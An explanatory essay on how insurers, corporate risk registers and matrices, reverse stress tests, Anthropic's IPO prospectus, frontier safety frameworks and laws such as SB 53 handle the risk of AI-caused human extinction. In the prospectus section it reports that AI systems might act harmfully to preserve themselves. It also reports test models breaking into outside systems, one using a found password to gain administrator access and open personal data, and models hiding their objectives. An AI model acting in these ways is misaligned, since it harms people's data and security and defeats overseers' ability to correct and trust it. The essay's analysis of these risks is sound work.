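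He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using records of ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in about 1.1% of country-years. The tail was fat, but the theorem would hold only if people's risk aversion were about 4 or more, and Weitzman used 2. However, national statistics cover only disasters that a statistics office survived to record, in a world where other countries could still trade and send aid, so they provide little evidence about a disaster that hits everyone.

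Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's theorem deals with outcomes and leaves out decisions. If nothing anyone does can change the probability of a terrible tail event, the event has no bearing on policy. He suggests using building codes near an earthquake fault to test whether the tail matters. Planners can work out how far back houses should stand for a 1-in-100-year earthquake, then for a 1-in-1,000-year and a 1-in-10,000-year one. If the distance soon stops changing, they can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and keeps growing, the decision depends on the tail.

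The same test is a reasonable way to think about extending an insurer's horizon. Unlike an earthquake, extinction is the worst outcome on the list, so no worse outcome further out can make the answer grow. The answer jumps once, at whatever horizon first includes extinction, and then stays the same. The difficulty is therefore estimating the size of the jump, rather than handling infinite sums. That size depends on a probability and a value, and reasonable people disagree about both by a factor of ten or far more.

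Nordhaus ended by naming other tail events that deserved attention, including asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

### Several catastrophes at once

If Jones is roughly right about AI, someone could make a similar case for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and the shares of output would soon add up to an impossible total. Martin and Pindyck (2015) address this problem in *Averting Catastrophes* and find that even when averting each catastrophe on its own is worth the cost, averting all of them may not be.

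Martin and Pindyck's "Averting Catastrophes" measures the benefit of removing a danger as the share of consumption people would permanently give up to be rid of it, and the cost as a permanent tax on consumption. Suppose society faces five unrelated catastrophes. People would give up 20% of consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 15%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But at a risk aversion of 2, removing one is as good, after costs, as a permanent 6.3% rise in consumption, removing two is as good as 8.4%, and removing three only 7.5%. Removing all five leaves people very slightly worse off than doing nothing.

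Each new tax falls on people already made poorer by the earlier ones, so it hurts more than the last, while the projects' benefits only add together. This matters only when the projects are large compared with the economy. A project costing 0.1% of output barely affects the others.

The 2015 model covers catastrophes that destroy consumption. In a follow-up, *Averting Catastrophes That Kill*, Martin and Pindyck added deaths and found that these also change how much people will pay to avert catastrophes and how the choices of which to avert affect one another. For a risk manager, this means a separate calculation for AI, such as Jones's, can show that the danger deserves substantial spending, but not how much it should get when the same budget must also cover other dangers.

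### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Insurance works because policyholders' bad years come at different times. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year, and their losses are unrelated. On average, 100 of them claim, for a total of $10 million. In a 1-in-200 year, about 127 claim, and $1,270 from each household is enough to cover them all.

Now suppose one event causes all the losses. In 99% of years nobody claims, and in the other 1% everybody does, for a total of $1 billion. To be sure of paying, the pool needs $100,000 from each household, which is what each would have to save without insurance.

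Most real risks fall between these cases. If every pair of policies has correlation ρ and each policy's loss has standard deviation σ, the variance of the average loss across n policies is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n). Adding policies shrinks only the second term. With 10,000 policies and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average loss is 1% of a single policy's. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 32%, and adding a million more policies would barely reduce it.

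Insurers deal with correlated losses by pooling them with unrelated ones. A hurricane insurer in Florida buys reinsurance from companies that also cover earthquakes in Japan. This can fail even for disasters that are far from global. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden showed in 2009 that, when losses have fat enough tails and insurers have limited liability, sharing risk among a modest number of insurers can leave each of them worse off. The market may then offer no cover even though it has enough capacity to share the risk widely.

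Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the insurance industry "in the aggregate", according to Nolan. Governments can cover some of the excess, but losses from extinction would be perfectly correlated across every policy, every country and every later year, so nobody could be added to the pool to share them.

### Are the probabilities too soft to use?

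The analysis above calculates with probabilities of extinction, but many people think those numbers aren't worth calculating with. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. An insurer can check its storm model against a century of storms, but someone who estimates a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can never learn whether that number was right. If extinction happens, no one will be left to check, and if it doesn't, that outcome was at least 90% likely whether the chance was 10% or 1%.

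The estimates also vary too much to average sensibly. The worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates that differed 167-fold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects well-known estimates from 10% to 99.9% and notes that many come without dates and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something looser. Axios reports that people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Some critics say the companies use such estimates to advertise how powerful their products are before selling shares.

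A deeper worry is that any probability above zero, even an invented one, can dominate a calculation if the loss is large enough. Nordhaus's $10 trillion asteroid is an example. A board that accepted such arguments would let whoever described the most horrible possibility determine its decisions.

These objections are good reasons not to put such an uncertain number into a capital requirement, because a figure that might be wrong by a factor of 100 is useless for comparing firms. But they don't justify leaving extinction out of every decision. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which is also an estimate and has less support than most of the others. Weitzman complained about this habit of treating small, imprecise probabilities as if they were zero. The 1-in-200 figure that regulators use every day also rests partly on extrapolation and judgement, as Frezal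 pointed out.

A planner can also ask how large the risk would have to be before acting made sense. Under Jones's simplified formula, with his baseline assumptions about how well spending works, the threshold is about a third of 1% over the decade, and below it the best amount to spend is zero. At constant rates, the sceptical group's estimate is about 0.016% a decade, far below the threshold. Hubinger's is at least 30 times above it. The 2026 panel's median expert estimates are about 0.2% to 0.4% a decade if AI progress is slow and 1.4% to 2.2% if it is rapid, but the panel was asked about an event that most people would survive.

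This still relies on uncertain numbers, because the threshold itself depends on how effective spending is. If spending is five times less effective than Jones assumes, the threshold rises to about 1.7%, and even the rapid-progress forecasts fall on both sides of it. But a planner in this position can work with a much rougher answer than an insurer needs. The planner needs to know whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or to several percent, and whether any spending would reduce it.

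## How do company risk registers treat an event that ends the company?

Companies outside insurance rarely try to calculate a risk's annual probability to a fraction of a percent. Their managers sort risks into a few broad bands and record them in a risk register, a table that gives each risk a score, a response and an owner (the manager responsible for it). On a typical register, human extinction could easily score lower than a website outage, even though rough bands ought to suit a danger so hard to estimate.

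### What goes into a register

Two common guides to filling in a register are COSO's 2017 framework, outlined earlier, and ISO 31000, the international standard titled *Risk management* (2018). ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a consequence as an outcome that affects those objectives. The objectives belong to the organisation. Anderson and Frigo's guide to COSO's framework, *Creating and Protecting Value* (2020), likewise describes the overall aim as better performance by the organisation.

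Read strictly, both guides would require a company to list extinction as a risk, because no company could meet its objectives if everyone were dead. Problems arise when managers score that risk.

Managers often fill in a register at a workshop. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), written by two Deloitte consultants for COSO, recommends bringing together people from departments such as law, technology and operations to rate each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood. In the paper's example, a company lists 60 risks, among them a rise in the price of copper and a strike lasting more than a week, and the board hears about the twelve rated "very high".

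People at a workshop mostly list what they can remember or easily imagine. Heath and colleagues, the actuaries who examined the 1-in-200 standard, estimated that people's working memory covers 20 to 40 years. They thought someone planning for a "reasonably foreseeable" bad event was much more likely to come up with a 1-in-20-year event than a 1-in-200-year one.

Managers then compare the scores with the company's risk appetite, which is often too vague to help. Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026), in *From Guidance to Action*, a guide for COSO, open with a fictional director whose board papers contain a coloured chart, a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph about risk appetite that doesn't tell her what to do. They want companies to write down what would make them stop, pause or change course. In the survey behind the guide, 98% of respondents thought enterprise risk management should play a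 more strategic role. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*, points out that enterprise risk management currently has little influence on business decisions. A company could therefore put extinction on its register, score it sensibly and still do nothing about it.

### Extinction on a five-by-five matrix

Many companies rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The most common size is five rows by five columns, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the oil-industry journal JPT of research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. Some companies multiply the likelihood and impact ratings to get a score.

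Suppose a retailer worth $4 billion uses the grid below. The likelihood bands come from Curtis and Carey's illustrative scale, and the dollar bands are invented. Shoplifting costs the retailer $2 million every year. A website outage would cost $30 million and happens about once in ten years. A warehouse fire would cost $600 million, and the retailer's managers give it a 1-in-200 chance each year. For comparison, suppose they give the same chance to bankruptcy and to human extinction.

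| Likelihood | Impact 1: under $5m | Impact 2: $5–25m | Impact 3: $25–100m | Impact 4: $100–500m | Impact 5: over $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: once in 2 years or more often | 5 (shoplifting) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: once in 2 to 25 years | 4 | 8 | 12 (website outage) | 16 | 20 |
| 3: once in 25 to 50 years | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: once in 50 to 100 years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: less than once in 100 years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (warehouse fire, bankruptcy, human extinction) |

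The fire, the bankruptcy and human extinction fall in the same cell of the risk matrix because the top impact band has no upper limit. The retailer would still be worth $3.4 billion after the fire, and its customers would shop elsewhere after the bankruptcy. Extinction at these odds means an average of 40 million deaths a year, but it scores 5, the same as shoplifting and lower than the website outage, which scores 12.

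Real scales also have no upper limit on their top category. On Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* page, the highest of three financial ratings starts at an annual loss of $10 million. The highest rating in Fleming College's *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating* starts at $3.5 million. Those thresholds are sensible for a university and a college. Thomas and his colleagues describe an oil-industry scale whose top category starts at $20 million, so a loss just over that amount gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP.

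On Curtis and Carey's scale, an event can get the top score of 5 without a large financial loss if it meets any one of several other criteria, such as deaths among employees or customers, prison for the company's leaders, or the departure of several senior managers. A register that follows this scale therefore counts deaths directly, not only through the cost of lawsuits. But one death is enough for a 5, so eight billion deaths would get the same score.

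The likelihood scale is open-ended too, because its lowest rating has no lower limit. The 2026 expert panel's annual figures for rapid AI progress get a rating of 1, and so does the sceptical group's figure, which is roughly a hundred times lower. Curtis and Carey also offer a scale for the whole life of a project, on which any chance below 10% gets the lowest rating, "rare". A project with a 9% chance of killing everyone would therefore be rated "rare". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in ten years would move extinction up one row in the retailer's grid, to a score of 10, which is still below the outage's score.

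Adding a sixth impact band for extinction would hardly help. In the bottom row, extinction would need an impact rating of 13 to beat the website outage, because ratings rise by one per band while losses rise four- or fivefold. Curtis and Carey warn that the ratings are only labels and aren't suitable for arithmetic, though they know some companies multiply them anyway. A company can instead colour the cells by judgement and give more weight to impact. If the retailer coloured the whole right-hand column red, its board would at least hear about extinction, along with the warehouse fire.

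### What matrices can't distinguish

Extinction is an extreme case of a general weakness in risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, which Cox calls range compression, and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

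Cox showed that rankings can be worse than random when rarer events do more damage. For example, suppose a company uses a two-by-two grid to rank hazards whose percentage chance and cost in millions of dollars always add up to 75. It rates a chance or cost above 50 as high. A hazard that is low on both gets green, and a hazard that is high on one gets yellow.

- A 40% chance of losing $35 million gets green. The average loss is $14 million.
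- A 5% chance of losing $70 million gets yellow. The average loss is $3.5 million.
- A 70% chance of losing $5 million also gets yellow. The average loss is again $3.5 million.

Every green hazard of this kind has an average loss of at least $12.5 million, and every yellow one has less. A manager who deals with yellow before green will therefore get every such comparison wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that this pattern is quite common, because many situations mix frequent small losses with rare large ones.

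In this example the matrix exaggerates the rare, expensive hazard. With an open-ended top band it would understate that hazard, because damage beyond the band's lower limit adds nothing to the score. Which error a company makes depends on where it draws the lines. If the retailer moved its lowest dollar boundary from $5 million to $1 million, the score for shoplifting would double to 10 and exceed the score for extinction, although neither risk had changed. Thomas and his colleagues found the same instability when they varied the boundaries systematically. They could find no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

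The matrix is defensible as a simple first filter. It gets people from different departments talking, and nobody needs training in statistics to use it. Curtis and Carey recommend a second stage in which analysts put numbers on the most important risks, and they let managers move a risk up the list if it threatens people's health or safety. A risk manager could use that latitude to move extinction up the list. But that would take a deliberate exception to the scoring, and the second stage would then run into the problems with claims, capital and dollar values described in earlier sections.

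### Four responses that become two

Once a risk has a score, its owner chooses a response. Curtis and Carey list four: accept, reduce, share or avoid the risk. Selby's *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms* (2024), a paper for a privacy consultancy, lists the same four but calls sharing "transfer", usually to an insurer.

Accepting a risk means deciding that the company can bear the loss. A retailer can accept shoplifting because it will still be in business next year. No company could bear extinction, and nearly all the people who would die have no say in how much risk the company tolerates. A manager can still write "accept" in the register, or accept the risk by doing nothing. Luttenton and colleagues observe that when leaders don't discuss how much risk they are taking, urgency, recent events or "the loudest voice in the room" often determines the level.

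A company can transfer a risk only if someone else can take the loss. Selby sorts harms from generative AI into four classes by how many claims they would produce and how large and how correlated those claims would be. The worst class, "disastrous harms", includes an attack on a developer that switches off the safeguards in every customer's copy of its model. Selby expects millions to hundreds of millions of claims from such an event and doubts that insurers could cover it. There would still be claimants, though, and a government might help them. Extinction would leave no insurers, customers or government, so no one could take over the loss.

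That leaves reducing the risk and avoiding it. Companies normally reduce a risk by making the event less likely or by limiting the damage. Curtis and Carey judge a company's vulnerability partly by whether it has crisis plans and has rehearsed them. Such plans are valuable because they might stop a smaller AI accident from leading to human extinction, but they can't limit the damage once everyone is dead. A company can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only by helping to prevent it.

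Avoiding a risk means stopping the activity that causes it. The retailer can't do this because it isn't building advanced AI, and it can do little else to make extinction less likely. COSO's 2017 framework describes a risk as a kind of request for resources, and the retailer would have nothing useful to use them for. Leaving extinction off the register is therefore sensible for the retailer and for almost every other company in the world.

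A company that builds the most capable AI models is in a different position, because it can spend more on safety or decline to build a particular system, though a rival may build it instead. Neither choice fits easily into a register that starts with the company's strategy and lists what might go wrong with it. COSO recognised this problem in its 2017 framework, which tells boards to consider whether a strategy fits the company's mission and what follows from choosing it, as well as the threats to a strategy they have already chosen. COSO warns that the greatest losses of value come from a strategy that doesn't fit the mission and from the consequences of the choice itself. An AI developer's board that took this advice would have to discuss extinction when it decided what to build, long before anyone scored the risk.

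### What the AI standards add

Several newer standards deal specifically with AI, and some cover harm well beyond the company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework in January 2023 that covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, including harm to society and to the planet. If an AI system presents catastrophic risks, NIST recommends that developers safely stop building and deploying it until they can manage those risks sufficiently. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it low.

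For a developer, this is much better advice than a score of 5 out of 25, since it tells the company to avoid a risk because of what might happen to other people. But the NIST framework is voluntary. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and gives no probability above which a catastrophic risk counts as present. One developer could put the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 0.01%, and both could go ahead believing they were following the framework.

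Two international standards from the same year describe procedures for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI that outside auditors can certify. A company that adopts it must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. The company chooses its own criteria for an acceptable risk, so a certificate shows that it has a process and follows it. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, to AI. It keeps the same definition of risk and sets no limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

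COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) has a narrower purpose. It advises managers to ask how fabricated answers, bias or manipulated prompts could stop a use of AI from meeting its objectives. In one example, an AI program matches financial records and may post an entry by itself only when its confidence passes a tested threshold. The paper's diagram of AI governance includes managing "reputational and social impacts". This guidance is useful for accountants and auditors, who shouldn't be expected to prevent extinction. COSO had already worked with a business group on 2018 guidance for bringing environmental, social and governance risks into enterprise risk management.

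None of these documents sets a numerical threshold at which a company must stop. Some frontier AI developers have written their own stopping rules, which the next section covers.

### Starting from failure

Risk managers at banks and insurers have to consider how their own company could end. In a reverse stress test, they start from the firm's failure and work back to the events that could cause it. In an ordinary stress test, they start with an event, such as a market crash, and calculate the loss.

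After the banking crisis, regulators turned to reverse stress testing. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended it, and Britain's Financial Services Authority made rules requiring banks and insurers to do it. Under the British rules, a firm has to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and judge how likely they are. If the chance of failure is higher than the firm's risk appetite allows, the firm must act to lower it.

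A firm fails in this sense when its customers, lenders and trading partners lose confidence and it can no longer carry on its business, which can happen before its money runs out. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, still met its capital requirements in 2007 when it ran out of lenders and its depositors queued to withdraw their savings.

The coastal insurer from earlier sections has a 0.2% chance each year of claims larger than its resources, because only storm E would exhaust them. An ordinary stress test with storm C would show it paying every claim and keeping about $300 million of capital. In a reverse stress test, the insurer works out what could put it out of business. It could fail in a year with storm C if investors refused to put in new money, rating agencies downgraded it and its brokers moved their customers elsewhere. It could also fail if storm C came with a $300 million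 fall in the value of its investments. Claims reach storm C's level or higher in 1% of years. If new money were never available after such a storm, the insurer's chance of failure would be 1% a year, five times the figure based on claims alone.

This method avoids the worst faults of the matrix. Nobody has to choose an impact band, because the impact is always the end of the firm. Managers also don't have to begin with a list of familiar disasters, so they have a better chance of finding causes that no workshop would have suggested. An AI developer that ran the exercise honestly might well identify human extinction as one of those causes.

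But the developer would then treat it as one cause of failure among several. Suppose its managers estimate these invented figures, and that at most one of the four causes could occur in any year.

| What ends the company | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Investors stop funding it | 5% |
| A rival's better model takes its customers | 3% |
| A court or regulator shuts it down | 1% |
| Its model kills everyone | 0.2% |

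The company's total chance of failure is 9.2%. Halving the risk of losing its funding would lower that total by 2.5 percentage points, while eliminating the risk of extinction would lower it by 0.2. A manager whose job is to keep the company alive would therefore work on the funding first, perhaps by releasing a more powerful model sooner. If that cut the funding risk from 5% to 2.5% but doubled the risk of extinction to 0.4%, it would count as an improvement under the test, because the total would fall from 9.2% to 6.9%.

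The test gives this result because it stops when the business fails, so it treats a bank's failure the same whether or not the rest of humanity dies too. Regulators use resolution plans, often called living wills, to consider what happens after a failure. In these plans, large banks explain how the authorities could wind them down while customers keep access to their money. The plans depend on another bank or the state still being there to take over the accounts.

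For a bank, stopping at failure is reasonable, since its supervisor wants to know whether it will survive and has other ways to protect its customers if it doesn't. The starting point matters much more for the AI developer. If its managers worked back from the death of its customers, the loss of funding would drop off the list and the model would be at the top.

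## What do AI developers and AI laws say about losses nobody survives?

Anthropic listed human extinction among the risk factors in the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, published on October 26, 2026. The risk factors section is the nearest thing to a public risk register from a company that builds the most capable AI models. It fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

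### Extinction as a business risk

In its SEC filing, Anthropic says that researchers, regulators and others, including some people inside the company, worry that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It says the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. It also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", because their goals don't match what people intended or they try to preserve themselves.

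Anthropic then tells investors what such events would do to the company. If its models improve too fast for its safety measures, it expects more accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. Ortutay also quotes a warning that an accident with a competitor's AI could hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the whole industry and leading governments to impose sweeping rules. In *Anthropic's IPO statement*, a critical blog post, Carpenter (2026) points to a passage about flaws that spread from one generation of models to the next and are hard to find or fix. The consequence Anthropic names is that its ability to release the most useful models "could be adversely affected".

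Anthropic's list, like COSO's framework, treats harm to outsiders as a cost to the company. After human extinction there would be no backlash, no regulation and no reputation to damage, so every cost on the list would be zero.

Nolan reports a warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, but this also assumes that people survive to make claims. Anthropic would first have to pay any uninsured claims from its own money, and it has far more than it used to. Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion liability might well bankrupt several AI start-ups. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could pay a $20 billion judgment, but probably not one for $500 billion.

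Journalists and critics searched the filing for its most alarming passages, and they quote no probability of extinction, no estimate of the loss and no level of risk at which Anthropic would stop building. People at the company have been more specific in public. Amodei has given his range of 10% to 25%, and Hubinger has put the risk above 10% within a decade. The State of AI, a website, quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system's goals match people's.

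Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misbehaving models as an everyday engineering problem. He also thinks it understates how much it would give up for safety.

The sentence ABC News quotes supports him, since it begins "Concerns have been raised" and doesn't say whether Anthropic shares them. But the company also discloses things it could have tried to minimise. Mills reports that four of its models got into outsiders' real computer systems during security tests. One of them used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond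 their assigned tasks. Nolan reports a warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on the filing's lack of numbers. An investor learns that extinction is possible but can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the chance is 0.01% or 25%.

The first amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, on November 2, put the company's commitments for computing power and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers don't want the computing power. Stopping to avoid the risk of extinction would therefore be expensive for Anthropic, because it would keep paying for idle computers.

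Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83 each and closed 17% higher on their first day of trading.

OpenAI has not yet had to publish its own version. It confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). It has since delayed its share sale to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

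### Why a prospectus takes this form

Six weeks before Anthropic's filing, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would handle "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk factor. The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" to buy. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In 1988, the US Supreme Court told judges to decide whether an event that may never happen is material by weighing its probability against its likely size for the company.

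Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, when investors lost fortunes on companies they knew little about. Prospectuses were meant to warn investors how they might lose their money. A shareholder who paid $83 loses $83 if Anthropic goes bankrupt, and the same amount if everyone dies.

Extinction might not affect which investment a purely financial investor chooses. Suppose someone with $83 can buy either one Anthropic share, which will be worth $120 in five years, or a bond that will be worth $100. If there is a 5% chance that everyone dies first, the share is worth $114 on average and the bond $95. The share is still worth 20% more, because extinction would wipe out both. The only financial difference is that a small chance of dying is a reason to spend the $83 now. A smaller disaster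 that bankrupted Anthropic but left the bond intact would matter much more to this investor, and most of the risk factors describe disasters of that kind.

The rules also give a company little reason to put a number on extinction. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but the protection doesn't cover an initial public offering. Investors who sued after an accident could use a published estimate as evidence, so it is safer for the company to describe the danger at length without giving figures. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

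The SEC requires companies with large exposures to interest rates or exchange rates to put figures on those risks, and VaR is one of the methods they may use. No rule requires a similar figure for the chance that a product kills people.

The law limits what shareholders can lose, and if they sue over a misleading prospectus, they can't recover more than the price at which the company offered the shares. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) objects that Anthropic had to warn only buyers of its shares, although everyone faces the danger.

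Chakravorti wants Anthropic to add to its prospectus a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He has helped to build a register of AI risks, with 103 entries so far, that records who bore each harm. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing content. Such information would fill a large gap in the prospectus, but a register of past harms can't include extinction, so the statement would also have to cover harms that haven't happened yet.

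Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This kind of objective would give a company following COSO's framework some basis for counting deaths among outsiders as a loss in their own right.

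Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in Delaware, where the law requires such companies to report to shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years. Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' profits and the interests of others the company affects, but the law doesn't say how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule, even if the company endangers them.

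### Thresholds for what a model can do

Developers deal with extinction more directly in their frontier safety frameworks, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add protections when it finds them. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which require the developer to put particular safeguards in place if a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

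The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is rated "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before it releases the model, and at the higher "Critical" level it needs them during development. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

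The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also deals with models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

Under early versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, argues that the pause was only ever implicit, and that Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. The essay adds that Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones in October 2024.

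A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the prospectus, writing that Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless its competitors do too.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI speeds up AI research itself. In the November 2 amendment, the company told investors that its internal estimates and expectations for future models showed it "may imminently meet" this definition, which Rijo describes as enough to trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz sees AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to competitors without such AI. Meeting the threshold would therefore both trigger the safety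 policy and fulfil the business plan, so a risk manager who reported it to the board would be reporting a danger and a commercial success.

None of these three frameworks gives an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and, without safeguards, there is a 2% chance each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would cut that chance to 0.2%, and safeguards that stop 99.9% would cut it to 0.002%. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind looks for risks at "manageable levels". Either company could decide that the weaker safeguards were good enough and still follow its policy. A European insurer has much less freedom, because its regulator requires it to keep the chance of ruin to at most 0.5% a year.

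Capability thresholds have an important advantage over probabilities, because a developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen but can't test the chance of a pandemic that has never happened. Experts' estimates of extinction risk can differ more than a hundredfold, and a rule that depended on their agreement might never take effect. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% can both accept that a certain ability calls for certain safeguards, but they would disagree sharply about how strong those safeguards need to be.

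OpenAI's framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the capability meets several criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. This criterion comes close to describing an unrecoverable loss, but OpenAI uses it only to choose which capabilities to track. Once OpenAI tracks a capability, it applies the same two levels whether the harm would kill thousands of people or everyone.

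### Fifty deaths or eight billion

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

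The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight and carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

The New York legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of the text with California's wording.

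The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to things such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. The act's accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, names four such risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

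| Document | Term | Floor in people | Floor in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | None | None |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

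California's definition of a catastrophic incident includes both one that kills 51 people and one that kills eight billion. The second is about 160 million times as deadly, but the law has no higher category for it. The top band of the retailer's risk matrix had the same problem.

A low threshold has practical advantages. Any event that killed everyone would also kill more than 50 people, so a law written for the smaller disaster covers extinction too. A judge can count deaths and add up repair bills, but nobody could prove in court that an accident would have caused human extinction if engineers hadn't stopped it. A low threshold also covers smaller accidents that regulators can learn from. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk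 of death or serious injury. Such a report might allow officials to stop a small loss of control from growing.

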